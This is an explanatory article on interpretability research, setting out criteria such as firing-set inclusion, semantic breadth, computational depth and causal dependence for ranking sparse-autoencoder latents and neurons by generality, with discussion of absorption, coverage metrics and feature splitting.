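# What makes one learned neural-network feature more general or lower-level than another

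## Features, dictionaries and the several meanings of "general" and "low-level"

A feature is a property of the input that a trained neural network represents internally. A language model may have one feature for commas and another for French text. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, often arrange features in hierarchies, describing one as broader, more abstract or lower-level than another. For example, a feature for punctuation marks is broader than a feature for commas.

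Researchers judge whether one feature is more general or lower-level than another in four ways. They look at when the two features are active, what they mean, how much computation comes before each, or whether one depends on the other. These tests can rank the same features differently, so evidence from one test may not support a claim based on another.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

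A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or a single mark such as a comma. The model first replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, then passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the standard design for language models, two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at one token can reflect earlier tokens. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately, using many small units called neurons.

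Each position in the text has its own running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output back in. If $x_0$ is the embedding and $o_k$ is the output of layer $k$, then after $\ell$ layers the stream holds

$$x_\ell = x_0 + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_\ell$$

Because layers only add to the stream, information from one layer stays there until a later layer cancels it. Finding a feature in the stream at layer 20 therefore does not show that layer 20 computed it. Layer 2 may have done so, or the information may have been in the embedding from the start.

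### Features as directions

The individual coordinates of the residual stream are not special because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers' weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space instead. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents each concept as a direction, and that the size of the vector's component along that direction gives the concept's strength. Under this hypothesis, the vector at a comma is roughly the sum of some amount of a "comma" direction, some amount of a "punctuation mark" direction, and contributions from whatever else the model represents there.

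A model can have many more such directions than its stream has dimensions, provided the directions overlap slightly and only a few features are active at once. This is called superposition. It makes the features hard to find because no simple change of coordinates separates them.

The hypothesis has exceptions. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* collects cases in which related concepts lie on curved shapes. Days of the week and months of the year form loops, and the years of history form a smooth curve. A single direction misses part of this structure. We can still ask whether "weekday" is broader than "Monday", but some of the methods below are harder to apply to a loop than to a direction.

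### How a sparse autoencoder encodes and decodes an activation

Researchers usually find feature directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the network being studied. An activation is any value or vector that a network computes as it runs; here it is usually the residual stream at one position. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an early and influential example, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

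An SAE has a dictionary of entries called latents. Given an activation $a$, it first computes how strongly each latent fires, and then rebuilds the activation from the latents that did. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, write the two steps as

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

In the first equation, the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ gives every latent a score for this activation, $b_{enc}$ shifts the scores, and $\sigma$ sets the low ones to zero. The most common choice of $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result $f$ is a long list of numbers, one per latent, most of them zero. In the second equation, each latent that fired contributes its decoder direction, a fixed column of $W_{dec}$, multiplied by how strongly it fired. The reconstruction $\hat{a}$ is the sum of these contributions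 plus the constant $b_{dec}$.

Training adjusts the matrices to make a loss small. In its common form the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j|$$

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The second penalises the total amount of firing, so that the SAE explains each activation with few latents. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Some designs drop the penalty and fix how many latents may fire. The dictionary is deliberately large. Chanin and colleagues studied public SAEs that Google DeepMind made for its Gemma 2 model, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents for a single layer.

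### Why a latent is only a measurement

This loss rewards an SAE for reconstructing activations with few active latents. It does not take into account what an activation means or how later layers of the model use it, so a latent that helps with reconstruction may or may not match a variable that the model itself uses. A latent is best treated as a measurement, and the feature as what that measurement is supposed to detect.

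Chanin and colleagues found a case where a feature is present in a model but the latent that appears to represent it doesn't fire. One latent in layer 3 of Gemma 2 looks like a detector for tokens that start with the letter S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of true cases it catches, and 1 is perfect). Yet it stays at zero on the token "short", even though the model can spell the word correctly and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, finds the first-letter information there. The cause is absorption, in which a latent for something narrower, here the word "short", fires in place of the broader latent on some inputs.

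A "punctuation mark" latent could fail to fire at commas in the same way, and a researcher who saw this would be wrong to conclude that the model does not treat commas as punctuation. This problem affects every criterion that relies on latents, though some more than others.

Researchers can also use single neurons, rather than latents, as their units. Most of the field had given up on neurons because one neuron often fires on seemingly unrelated inputs, but several groups returned to them late in 2026. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks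 Are 'Already Clean'*. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

That objection is partly about generality. A neuron that fires on every kind of car responds to one concept if "car" counts as one, and to dozens if each model of car counts separately. Cammarata reports that small image networks have a single car neuron, while larger ones have many neurons for specific cars. The four criteria apply to neurons much as they do to latents, since a neuron also fires on only some tokens and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

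### Four criteria and two scales

The criteria, in one sentence each, are these:

1. By inclusion of firing sets, one feature is more general than another if it fires on every token where the other fires, and on further tokens too.
2. By semantic generality, one feature is more general than another if its meaning is broader, as every comma is a punctuation mark but not every punctuation mark is a comma.
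3. By computational depth, one feature is lower-level than another if the network needs fewer successive processing steps to compute it from the input.
4. By causal dependence, one feature is lower-level than another if the network uses it to compute the other, so that ablating it (removing its contribution) changes the other.

The first criterion is the usual one in SAE research. Chanin and colleagues, for instance, call $f_1$ the parent and $f_2$ the child when $f_2 \Rightarrow f_1$, meaning that $f_1$ fires whenever $f_2$ does. This criterion is easy to confuse with the second, because a feature with a broader meaning normally fires more broadly too. But when a feature fires depends on both the network and the collection of texts. In a collection that contains only English, a feature for English text would fire on every comma, which would make it the parent of a comma feature even though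 a comma is not a kind of English.

The first two criteria concern how much a feature covers, and the last two concern where it occurs in a computation. "General versus specific" and "high-level versus low-level" may therefore be two scales, though people often treat them as one. For example, "punctuation mark" is a more general feature than "comma", but the two hardly differ in depth, because a model can recognise either from a single token.

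The more general of two features can be either the lower-level or the higher-level one. "Comma inside a date" is narrower than "comma" and takes more work to compute, because computing it requires information from neighbouring tokens. But "reference to a capital city, by name or by description" is broader than the token "Reykjavik" and also takes more work to compute, because it has to fire on phrases like "the city where the Icelandic parliament meets".

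### "General" in research on transfer between tasks

Older work on image networks used "general" in another way. The first layer of a network trained on photographs nearly always learns Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a certain angle, and detectors for blobs of colour. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) called these features general because they appear regardless of the image collection and with almost any training objective. They called the last layer's features specific because each output unit stands for one class in the training task. To measure generality in the layers between, they defined the generality of features learned on a task A as the extent to which a network can use them for another task B.

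Their main experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and split its 1,000 classes at random into two halves. They trained an eight-layer network on half A, copied its first $n$ layers into a new network, kept those layers fixed, and trained the remaining layers on half B. If the new network did as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied layers counted as general, at least with respect to B. Copying the first one or two layers caused almost no loss of accuracy, copying three caused a slight loss, and copying four to seven caused a larger one.

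Some of that loss was unrelated to generality. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from a network trained on task B into a new network for the same task. Accuracy still fell when they froze the middle layers, because neurons in neighbouring layers had adapted to one another during the first training and the retrained upper layers could not recover that fit. This effect accounts for most of the loss at layers 3 to 5. Specialisation to the old task becomes the main cause only at layers 6 and 7.

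*Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018) keeps this sense of "general" and applies it to networks that don't work with images, but reports that the transfer protocol takes too much computation to run across a continuous range of tasks.

In SAE research, by contrast, a feature is general when it covers many narrower ones, as "math" covers "algebra" and "geometry". The two usages can rank the same features in opposite orders. An edge detector is general in the transfer sense because many tasks can reuse it, but it doesn't cover "tabby cat" the way "animal" does. A feature for "animal" is broader, but an image network probably computes it in its upper layers, where Yosinski and colleagues found features more closely tied to the original task. General features are therefore the low-level ones in the transfer literature, but in a tree of concepts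 they are at the top, and many writers would call them high-level.

The transfer test also scores a whole layer rather than a single feature, and the score depends on the choice of the second task, B. When Yosinski and colleagues put man-made objects in one half and natural ones in the other, the features scored as less general under the same procedure. Whether "punctuation mark" covers "comma" does not depend on a second task.

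### Features that do not compare at all

A hierarchy does not have to rank every pair of its members. Mathematicians call a ranking a partial order if it meets three conditions. Everything ranks at least as high as itself. No two different things each rank at least as high as the other. The ranking is also transitive, meaning that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Ordering whole numbers by size ranks every pair, which makes it a total order, but ordering sets by inclusion leaves some pairs unranked.

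The features "comma" and "French text" fire on overlapping sets of tokens, but neither set contains the other, because many commas occur outside French and most French tokens are not commas. By inclusion, then, neither feature is more general. This is a correct result, not a failure of measurement, and among thousands of latents on unrelated subjects, most pairs will give the same result. Depth, by contrast, assigns every feature a number of steps, so any two features can be ranked or tied, even if they have nothing to do with each other.

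Inclusion measured on real data may also fail to be a partial order. Two latents with different meanings may fire on exactly the same tokens in a dataset, so each contains the other and inclusion cannot rank them. Allowing for error causes more trouble, but few latents contain another perfectly, so a researcher might accept A as the parent of B when A fires on at least 95% of B's tokens. Suppose B fires on 1,000 tokens and A fires on 950 of them, while C fires on only 50 tokens, 48 of which B also fires on. A then counts as B's parent and B as C's. But those 48 tokens may all be among the 50 that A misses, in which case A fires on at most 2 of C's 50 tokens even though it is the parent of C's parent.

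## Inclusion of firing sets as a test of generality

Strict inclusion requires a parent latent P to fire on every token where its child C fires. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, call this rule activation implication. They apply it to SAEs trained on image models, so their firing sets contain images instead of tokens.

Real latents often miss a few tokens, so researchers measure how close a pair comes to the rule. If $P$ and $C$ stand for the two firing sets, and $|C|$ for the number of tokens in $C$, then

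$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|P \cap C|}{|C|}$$

and P counts as a parent of C if coverage exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose a comma latent fires on 4,000 tokens in a collection, a punctuation latent fires on 12,000, and both fire on 3,800. The punctuation latent then covers 3,800/4,000, or 95%, of the comma latent's tokens, while the comma latent covers 3,800/12,000, or about 32%, of the punctuation latent's. With a threshold of 90%, "punctuation" is the parent of "comma" and not the reverse. The second calculation is needed because two latents that fire on nearly the same tokens would each cover the other, and neither would be broader.

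Grandien and colleagues also use a threshold of 90%, but they weight each input by how strongly the child fires on it, so missing a strong firing lowers the coverage more. Suppose the comma latent fires at strength 10 on the 200 commas that the punctuation latent misses, and at strength 2 on the other 3,800. The weighted coverage is then 7,600/9,600, or 79%, and the pair fails. On a standard SAE with 6,144 latents, trained on the image model CLIP, their procedure placed about a third of the latents in a hierarchy. Some of the rest had no parent or child that met the threshold, and the procedure removed others, such as latents in small isolated groups and latents with very many children.

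### Masked cosine similarity

Many SAE researchers look for parents with a related procedure called masked cosine similarity, which accounts for how strongly both latents fire. It compares the two latents' activations only on tokens where one of them fires. Because activations are never negative, the result ranges from 0, when the latents never fire together, to 1, when their activations are proportional. The original version calculates this on each latent's firing set and keeps the larger result, so it can link two latents but can't be used to tell which is the parent.

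Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, made the measure directional by keeping only the tokens where the candidate child fires. If $p(x)$ and $c(x)$ are the two activations on token $x$, this gives

$$\text{MCS} = \frac{\sum_{x \in C} p(x)\,c(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x \in C} p(x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{x \in C} c(x)^2}}$$

They then multiplied the result by the ratio of the child's maximum activation to the parent's, hoping to give less weight to latents that barely fire, and linked pairs that scored above 0.6. They used these links to trace latents from small dictionaries into larger ones. Some latents had several parents, so the links did not form a strict tree. In their diagrams, they kept only the highest-scoring parent.

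The formula is closely related to coverage. If we replace every activation with 1 for firing and 0 for not firing, the numerator becomes $|P \cap C|$ and the denominator becomes $\sqrt{|P \cap C|}\,\sqrt{|C|}$, so the formula reduces to the square root of coverage. This simplified version ranks pairs in the same order as coverage, and a threshold of 0.6 on it would require coverage of only 36%.

Information about activation strength does not seem to help. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared four variants, using graded or binary activations, each with and without the scaling. By the paper's own test, the binary version without scaling found the best pairs, and the graded version with scaling found the worst.

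Grandien and colleagues built hierarchies using both coverage and masked cosine similarity. As expected, those based on masked cosine similarity had lower coverage. The extreme case was a matching pursuit SAE, which picks latents one at a time, each to account for what the earlier ones left unexplained. With CLIP, they found no parents in this SAE when they used coverage. When they used masked cosine similarity, they linked about 500 latents, but on average the supposed parents fired on only 12% of the inputs where their children fired.

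### Texts, thresholds and base rates

Coverage depends on the collection of texts as well as on the two latents. In a collection of court rulings, a "legal text" latent might fire on 490 of the 500 tokens where a "plaintiff" latent fires, for coverage of 98%. If we add news articles where the plaintiff latent fires on 500 more tokens, and the legal latent fires on 100 of those, coverage falls to 59% even though neither latent has changed.

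Small firing sets add sampling error. Grandien and colleagues discard any latent that fires on fewer than 20 of their 500,000 images. Even at 20 firings, a parent that covers 18 of them has a measured coverage of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 97%.

The result also depends on what counts as firing. The usual threshold is zero, so even the faintest activation counts. Raising the parent's threshold can only lower coverage, because it removes tokens from $P$. Raising the child's threshold can move coverage either way, depending on whether the parent fires on the tokens that drop out. Some SAEs also let only a fixed number of latents fire on each input, so a punctuation latent may have a positive score on a comma and still not fire because other latents scored higher.

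A parent's base rate, the share of all tokens on which it fires, matters most when it is high. A latent that fires on 95% of tokens at random will cover about 95% of almost any other latent's firing set, and will pass as its parent. One correction is to divide coverage by the base rate. With $N$ tokens in the collection, this ratio, called lift, is

$$\text{lift} = \frac{|P \cap C| / |C|}{|P| / N}$$

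A lift of 1 means that the parent fires on the child's tokens at the same rate as on tokens overall. The random latent has a lift of about 1, while the punctuation latent, which fires on 95% of the child's tokens and 12% of all tokens, has a lift of 7.9.

Lift cannot replace coverage, though, because it doesn't show which latent is the parent. The formula simplifies to $N|P \cap C| / (|P||C|)$, which stays the same when P and C are swapped, so "comma" also has a lift of 7.9 over "punctuation". Lift also favours narrow parents, because it can never exceed $N/|P|$. A latent that fires on 20% of tokens cannot score above 5, however good a parent it is. Lift works best as a second check, after coverage has shown which latent is broader.

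Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show how much the base rate matters in practice in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. For each latent in a set of SAEs for Gemma 2, they defined its parent as the least frequent latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens where the child fired. When the parent fired on under 1% of all tokens, its meaning was a broader category than the child's in 70% of pairs, as "news media" is for "Reuters" and "CNN". But 87% of the children had a parent that fired on at least 1% of all tokens.

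### Two false parents in GPT-2 small

Cao and colleagues examined what goes wrong in individual pairs, using SAEs with about 24,000 latents trained on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Their first case is a latent that fires on about 20% of the test tokens, with no pattern they could interpret. Its decoder direction lies close to the direction in which the model's activations vary most. It resembles the latents studied in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), which fire on more than a tenth of tokens. This latent had perfect coverage of most of the interpretable, less frequent latents they checked, which made it the "parent" of a long list of unrelated features.

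Using lift would not remove this false positive. A dense latent that has a base rate of 20% and fires wherever certain other latents do has a lift of 5, far above chance. It does fire more often where those latents fire, but that doesn't make it a broader version of them.

In the second case, the parent fires much less often, mainly on words about time, such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. Coverage gives it three children. Two are sensible, including one that represents "Monday", but the third fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent fires only weakly on those political words, but with a threshold of zero, these weak activations count as much as the strong ones on "today".

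Both examples come from Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE, which stops a latent from firing unless its assigned parent fires. That rule alone can produce perfect coverage. But Cao and colleagues found the same kind of error in a Matryoshka SAE, which has no such rule. One of its latents had a coverage of 0.98 but a completely different meaning from its supposed parent.

### Adding a condition on directions

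To catch these errors, Cao and colleagues propose a second condition, that a parent's decoder direction should help reconstruct its child's concept. For example, the model's vector at "Monday" should contain a general "time" direction and something specific to Monday.

Comparing the two decoder directions would not test this. If the parent supplies the shared part, the child only has to supply the rest, so the two directions can be nearly at right angles. Among pairs with perfect coverage, their cosine similarity was only about 0.04 in a Tree SAE and 0.06 in a standard SAE.

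Cao and colleagues therefore estimate the direction of the child's whole concept separately. They train a linear probe to distinguish the tokens where the child fires from all others, and use the probe's weights as this direction, $d_c^*$. If $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the decoder directions of the parent and child, the reconstruction score is

$$S_{res} = \min(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p)$$

When all the vectors have length 1, each product is a cosine similarity. Taking the smaller one means that both latents must align with the concept.

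For example, in two dimensions, the time latent might point along $(1, 0)$, the Monday latent along $(0, 1)$, and the probe for Monday along $(0.6, 0.8)$. The probe's alignment is 0.6 with the parent (time) and 0.8 with the child (Monday), so the pair scores 0.6 even though the two decoder directions are at right angles. A probe for the political latent would have almost no time component, so the score would be close to zero.

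The condition handles both false parents correctly. The time latent aligned well with the probes for its two sensible children and much less with the probe for the political one. Cao and colleagues trained probes on the ten latents that the dense latent covered best, and it aligned so poorly with those probes that most latents in the dictionary ranked above it.

In a larger test, they sampled 100 parents from each SAE, all from the half of the dictionary that fires more often, and used masked cosine similarity to find candidate children. For the Tree SAE, they also tested the parent-child pairs that its design assigns. A pair passed if the parent's and child's decoder directions were both among the five in the dictionary that aligned best with the child's probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more passing pairs than standard, Matryoshka or matching pursuit SAEs. Their assigned pairs did slightly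 better than the pairs that masked cosine similarity found in the same SAEs, though some still failed.

This comparison favours the Tree SAE, because its training loss pushes a parent's direction towards its child's concept. A high pass rate shows that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-2 itself arranges those features in a hierarchy.

In a separate experiment on standard SAEs, Cao and colleagues took 100 random parents and ranked the 20 best-covered children of each. The better-covered children were generally more likely to pass the direction test, so coverage is usually informative about whether two latents are related, despite the failures.

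### Why alignment does not settle which feature is broader

Alignment with the child's probe shows that the parent's direction is a component of the child's concept, but a component need not be a broader category. In Cao and colleagues' own example, a latent that fires on "Mon" and "Poly", apparently as number prefixes, aligned with the "Monday" probe slightly better than the time latent did. By alignment alone, it would be the better parent, even though Monday is a kind of time expression and not a number prefix.

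The score treats the two latents differently because the probe learns from the child's firings and not the parent's. In the two-dimensional example, swapping them would give a low score if the probe for "time" pointed along $(1, 0)$. But this asymmetry concerns which direction is part of which concept, not how many cases each feature applies to. Cao and colleagues therefore keep coverage as a separate requirement, and any claim that one feature is broader still depends on coverage.

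### Hierarchical concepts as nested sets

Zhang and colleagues formalize inclusion by treating a concept as the set of inputs it applies to. "Comma" is then narrower than "punctuation mark" because the first set lies inside the second. In an ideal SAE, the firing sets of the matching latents would be nested in the same way.

They organise latents with formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that pairs sets of objects with the attributes they share. Here the objects are inputs and the attributes are latents. Each node in the hierarchy pairs a group of latents with all the inputs on which every latent in the group fires. The group must include every latent that fires on all those inputs.

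If a text has two commas, a full stop and a question mark, and a punctuation latent fires on all four while a comma latent fires only on the commas, there are two nodes. The broader node contains all four tokens and the punctuation latent, and the narrower one contains the two commas and both latents. Nodes lower in the hierarchy have fewer tokens and more latents.

If a second latent fires on exactly the same two commas, it joins the narrower node. Inclusion now ranks nodes instead of individual latents, which settles the ordering problem for features with equal firing sets. Sharing a node doesn't show that the two latents represent the same feature. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) points out that the answer depends on whether one compares decoder directions, activation patterns, effects on the model's output or written explanations. Two latents can have the same activation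 pattern and differ in the other three respects. For example, one might represent commas and the other the ends of clauses, in a collection where these happen to coincide.

Near-duplicate latents are common in some SAEs. Grandien and colleagues measured them with the Jaccard index, the number of inputs on which two latents both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. In the SAE with the deepest hierarchy, about 1,700 of roughly 3,300 latents had an index above 0.5 with a sibling, another child of the same parent.

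Zhang and colleagues also tested whether concepts that are nested by definition have nested firing sets. They used spelling, because every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s", and ran the test on 36 SAEs for Gemma 2. For each prefix, they took the least frequent latent that fired on at least 70% of the prefix's tokens. Of 58,104 nested pairs of prefixes, only 0.8% had strictly nested firing sets. In 39% of pairs, both prefixes led to the same latent, and in 29% the sets were not nested at all. One reason is that the latent for a letter often fires when that letter appears anywhere near the start of a token. The prefix "tw" can therefore be grouped under the latent for "w" instead of the one for "t".

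Inclusion can also appear where the concepts have no hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on points in a plane, grouped into 12 overlapping clusters, none of which was a subcategory of another. For each cluster, they took the latents that fire on the whole cluster and found the region where all of them are active. The regions for inner clusters covered 92–95% of their neighbours further out, while the regions for those outer neighbours covered only 70–73% of the inner clusters. They attribute this to the shape of the firing regions. A ReLU latent fires everywhere on one side of a straight boundary, so a latent that fires on an inner cluster tends to fire on whatever lies beyond it.

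### Inclusion for graded activations

A firing set records only whether a latent fires on each token. To account for strength, one could require the parent's activation $p(x)$ to be at least the child's activation $c(x)$ on every token $x$. This is the same as requiring inclusion at every activation threshold, because whenever the child exceeds a threshold, the parent must exceed it too.

Grandien and colleagues measure a looser version, which they call activation dominance. Of the inputs where both features fire, this is the share on which the parent fires at least as strongly as the child. They expect dominance to hold on average but not on every input, since a model can detect a racket in a photograph with high confidence but be uncertain whether it is for tennis or squash. In standard SAEs, dominance was low even among pairs that passed the 90% coverage threshold. They attribute this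 to a gradual form of absorption, in which a strongly active child reduces its parent's activation without bringing it to zero.

Comparing strengths also assumes that the two latents share a scale. Doubling a latent's activations and halving the length of its decoder direction leaves an SAE's reconstruction unchanged, but doing this to the parent can make it stronger than the child on inputs where it was weaker before. Fixing every decoder direction at length 1 prevents this rescaling, though equal activations may still not represent equal evidence. A parent that is stronger when both latents fire also may not fire on all of the child's inputs. In the matching pursuit SAE, the parents identified by masked cosine similarity were at least as strong as their children on 94% of the inputs where both fired, but they did not fire on most of the inputs where their children fired.

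## How training a sparse autoencoder changes which features contain which

An SAE's comma latent and its punctuation latent may never fire on the same token, although every comma is a punctuation mark. This can happen even when the model itself represents both features perfectly, because the SAE's training loss rewards using few latents. The SAE's dictionary size and design also affect which firing sets contain which.

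### How a sparsity penalty produces absorption

Suppose a model represents "punctuation mark" and whatever is specific to commas as perpendicular unit vectors, $p$ and $c$. At a comma, the activation is $p + c$. At a rarer mark for which the SAE has no separate latent, such as a semicolon, it is just $p$.

An SAE can encode the comma faithfully, with a punctuation latent along $p$ and a comma latent along $c$, each firing at strength 1. It can also use a single latent along $p + c$ and leave the punctuation latent inactive. Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. The L1 penalty sums the latents' activations, while the L0 penalty counts the latents that fire. Decoder directions usually have length 1, so the combined latent points along $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ and must fire at strength $\sqrt{2}$.

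| Penalty at a comma | Faithful code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |

The absorbed code is cheaper under both penalties. Chanin and colleagues also prove that, under L1, an SAE can reach it gradually. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The punctuation latent's encoder looks for $p - \delta c$, so at a comma this latent fires at strength $1 - \delta$. The comma latent fires at strength 1, and its decoder supplies what is missing:

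$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

As $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, the reconstruction stays perfect and the total firing at a comma, $2 - \delta$, falls from 2 to 1. It ends at 1 instead of $\sqrt{2}$ because the proof lets decoder directions grow longer than 1. If their length is fixed at 1, the total is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.62 at the halfway point and 1.41 at the end. Training lowers the loss in small steps, so it can reach absorption without the loss ever having to rise.

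Coverage, by contrast, stays complete as long as $\delta$ is below 1 and the firing threshold is zero, because the punctuation latent still fires faintly at every comma. At $\delta = 1$, coverage drops to zero, even though the meanings are still nested and the model hasn't changed. The comma latent's decoder direction still includes part of the parent and now has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $p$, although its encoder still responds only to $c$. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch between encoder and decoder could help researchers detect absorption, and perhaps recover the hierarchy behind it.

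### Absorption in artificial data

Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial activations, where they knew the true features. They built 50-dimensional vectors from four features at right angles to one another. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. They then trained an SAE with four latents on these vectors. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four.

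They then changed one of the rare features so that it occurred only together with the common one, still in 5% of inputs. The common feature's latent stopped firing on those inputs, and the rare feature's latent learned the sum of the two features' directions. The other two latents were unaffected. The common feature's latent therefore had zero coverage of the rare feature, even though the common feature was present whenever the rare one was.

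Absorption was only partial when the data was less regular. When the common feature varied in strength, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on inputs where both features had strength 1. It didn't fire at all once the common feature's strength fell to 0.75. When the rare feature occurred without the common one in 5% of its cases, the common feature's latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both features. In such cases, coverage depends heavily on the threshold for counting a latent as firing.

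Replacing the L1 penalty with a limit on the average number of active latents does not prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues tested such an SAE in a similar experiment with 12 features and found the same pattern, because absorption leaves one fewer latent active and the SAE can then use another to reconstruct something else.

### Absorption in language models

In Gemma 2, the main latent for tokens that start with S does not fire on "short", but a latent for the word itself does. Chanin and colleagues found that this second latent also carries the spelling information. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

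They then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and ablated one latent at a time. Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe before ablating it. The model was therefore using letter information that the SAE had stored in a word latent.

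To measure how common absorption is, they looked for tokens where the probe identifies the first letter but none of the main latents for that letter fire. They counted absorption only if one other latent, aligned with the probe, had a much larger ablation effect than the rest. This method misses partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents, so it probably underestimates the rate. They still found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 and their own for Qwen2 and Llama 3.2. The rate rose with larger dictionaries and with stricter sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues applied the same method to a standard SAE with about 65,000 latents and an average of 40 active per token, and measured an absorption rate of 0.49.

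Absorption is unusually easy to check for first-letter features because spelling determines which tokens belong to each letter. For most pairs of latents, nobody has a list of which tokens belong, so a researcher who finds no parent latent can't easily tell whether absorption is the cause.

### When a whole family collapses into one direction

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give a formula that predicts when an SAE will represent a family of concepts, such as "apple", "banana" and "pear", only by the direction its members share. They call this outcome "absorption", but that word has a different meaning here, so we call it "collapse".

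In their model, each child has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is shared by the family, $r_i$ is specific to the child, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the specific part. All the $v$ and $r_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles. If $k$ children are present at once and every active latent costs $\lambda$, then using one latent per child costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. A single latent along $v$ costs only $\lambda$, but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The two totals are equal at

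$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

and above this value collapse is cheaper. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and three children present, $\lambda_c = 0.25 \times 3/2 = 0.375$, where both codes cost 1.125.

With only one child present, there is no such threshold. One child latent incurs the same sparsity penalty as one parent latent and leaves no error, so collapsing to the parent latent alone never lowers the loss. This is usual for punctuation, since a token is normally a comma or a full stop but not both. In this model, the alternative to collapse is also what Chanin and colleagues would call absorption, because each child latent includes the shared direction and no parent latent fires.

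Zhang, Yuan and colleagues first checked the formula in simulations, where it predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings. But the simulations compared the same two losses that the formula comes from, so training actual SAEs is a harder test. In 12 of 16 settings, the switch happened close to where the researchers expected. In the other four, all with families of 16, the SAE kept both parent and child latents.

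They also tested the idea on Pythia-160m, a small language model, using word families from WordNet, a database that arranges English word meanings by category. Before the experiment, they predicted that words in families with a lower estimated threshold would more often share the same strongest latent. The prediction required a correlation of −0.6 or below, but they found +0.41, mostly because the families differed in size.

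They then developed another measure, which compares how well the SAE's decoder directions match a family's shared direction with how well they match the individual children. On families held out for the final test, this measure had a correlation with the estimated threshold of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, controlling for family size. Randomly assembled families did not reproduce the result.

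The correlations support only part of the formula. The estimated threshold uses family size in place of $k$, so only $\alpha^2$ varies once size is held constant. The results suggest that SAEs represent the shared direction more prominently in families whose members differ less, but they do not test the factor $k/(k-1)$ that makes the prediction specific.

### Feature splitting and composite latents

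If every kind of punctuation mark has its own latent that has absorbed the general punctuation feature, the general punctuation latent no longer fires and disappears from the dictionary. This is called feature splitting, and it is more common in larger dictionaries because they have room for more specialised latents.

Splitting a feature into several latents can be harmless. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". A probe using two latents identified L words much better than a probe using one, and adding a third made little difference. For the letter N, one latent was enough. The two L latents are easy to find and combine, unlike a latent with unexplained gaps.

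In a hierarchy based on coverage, though, splitting removes parents. Without a general punctuation latent, "comma" is at the top of the hierarchy. The parent may still exist in a smaller SAE. In a 300-latent SAE for a model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a female-words latent that fired on "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. The smaller SAE's female-words latent therefore covers the "Lily" latent, but the larger SAE's does not.

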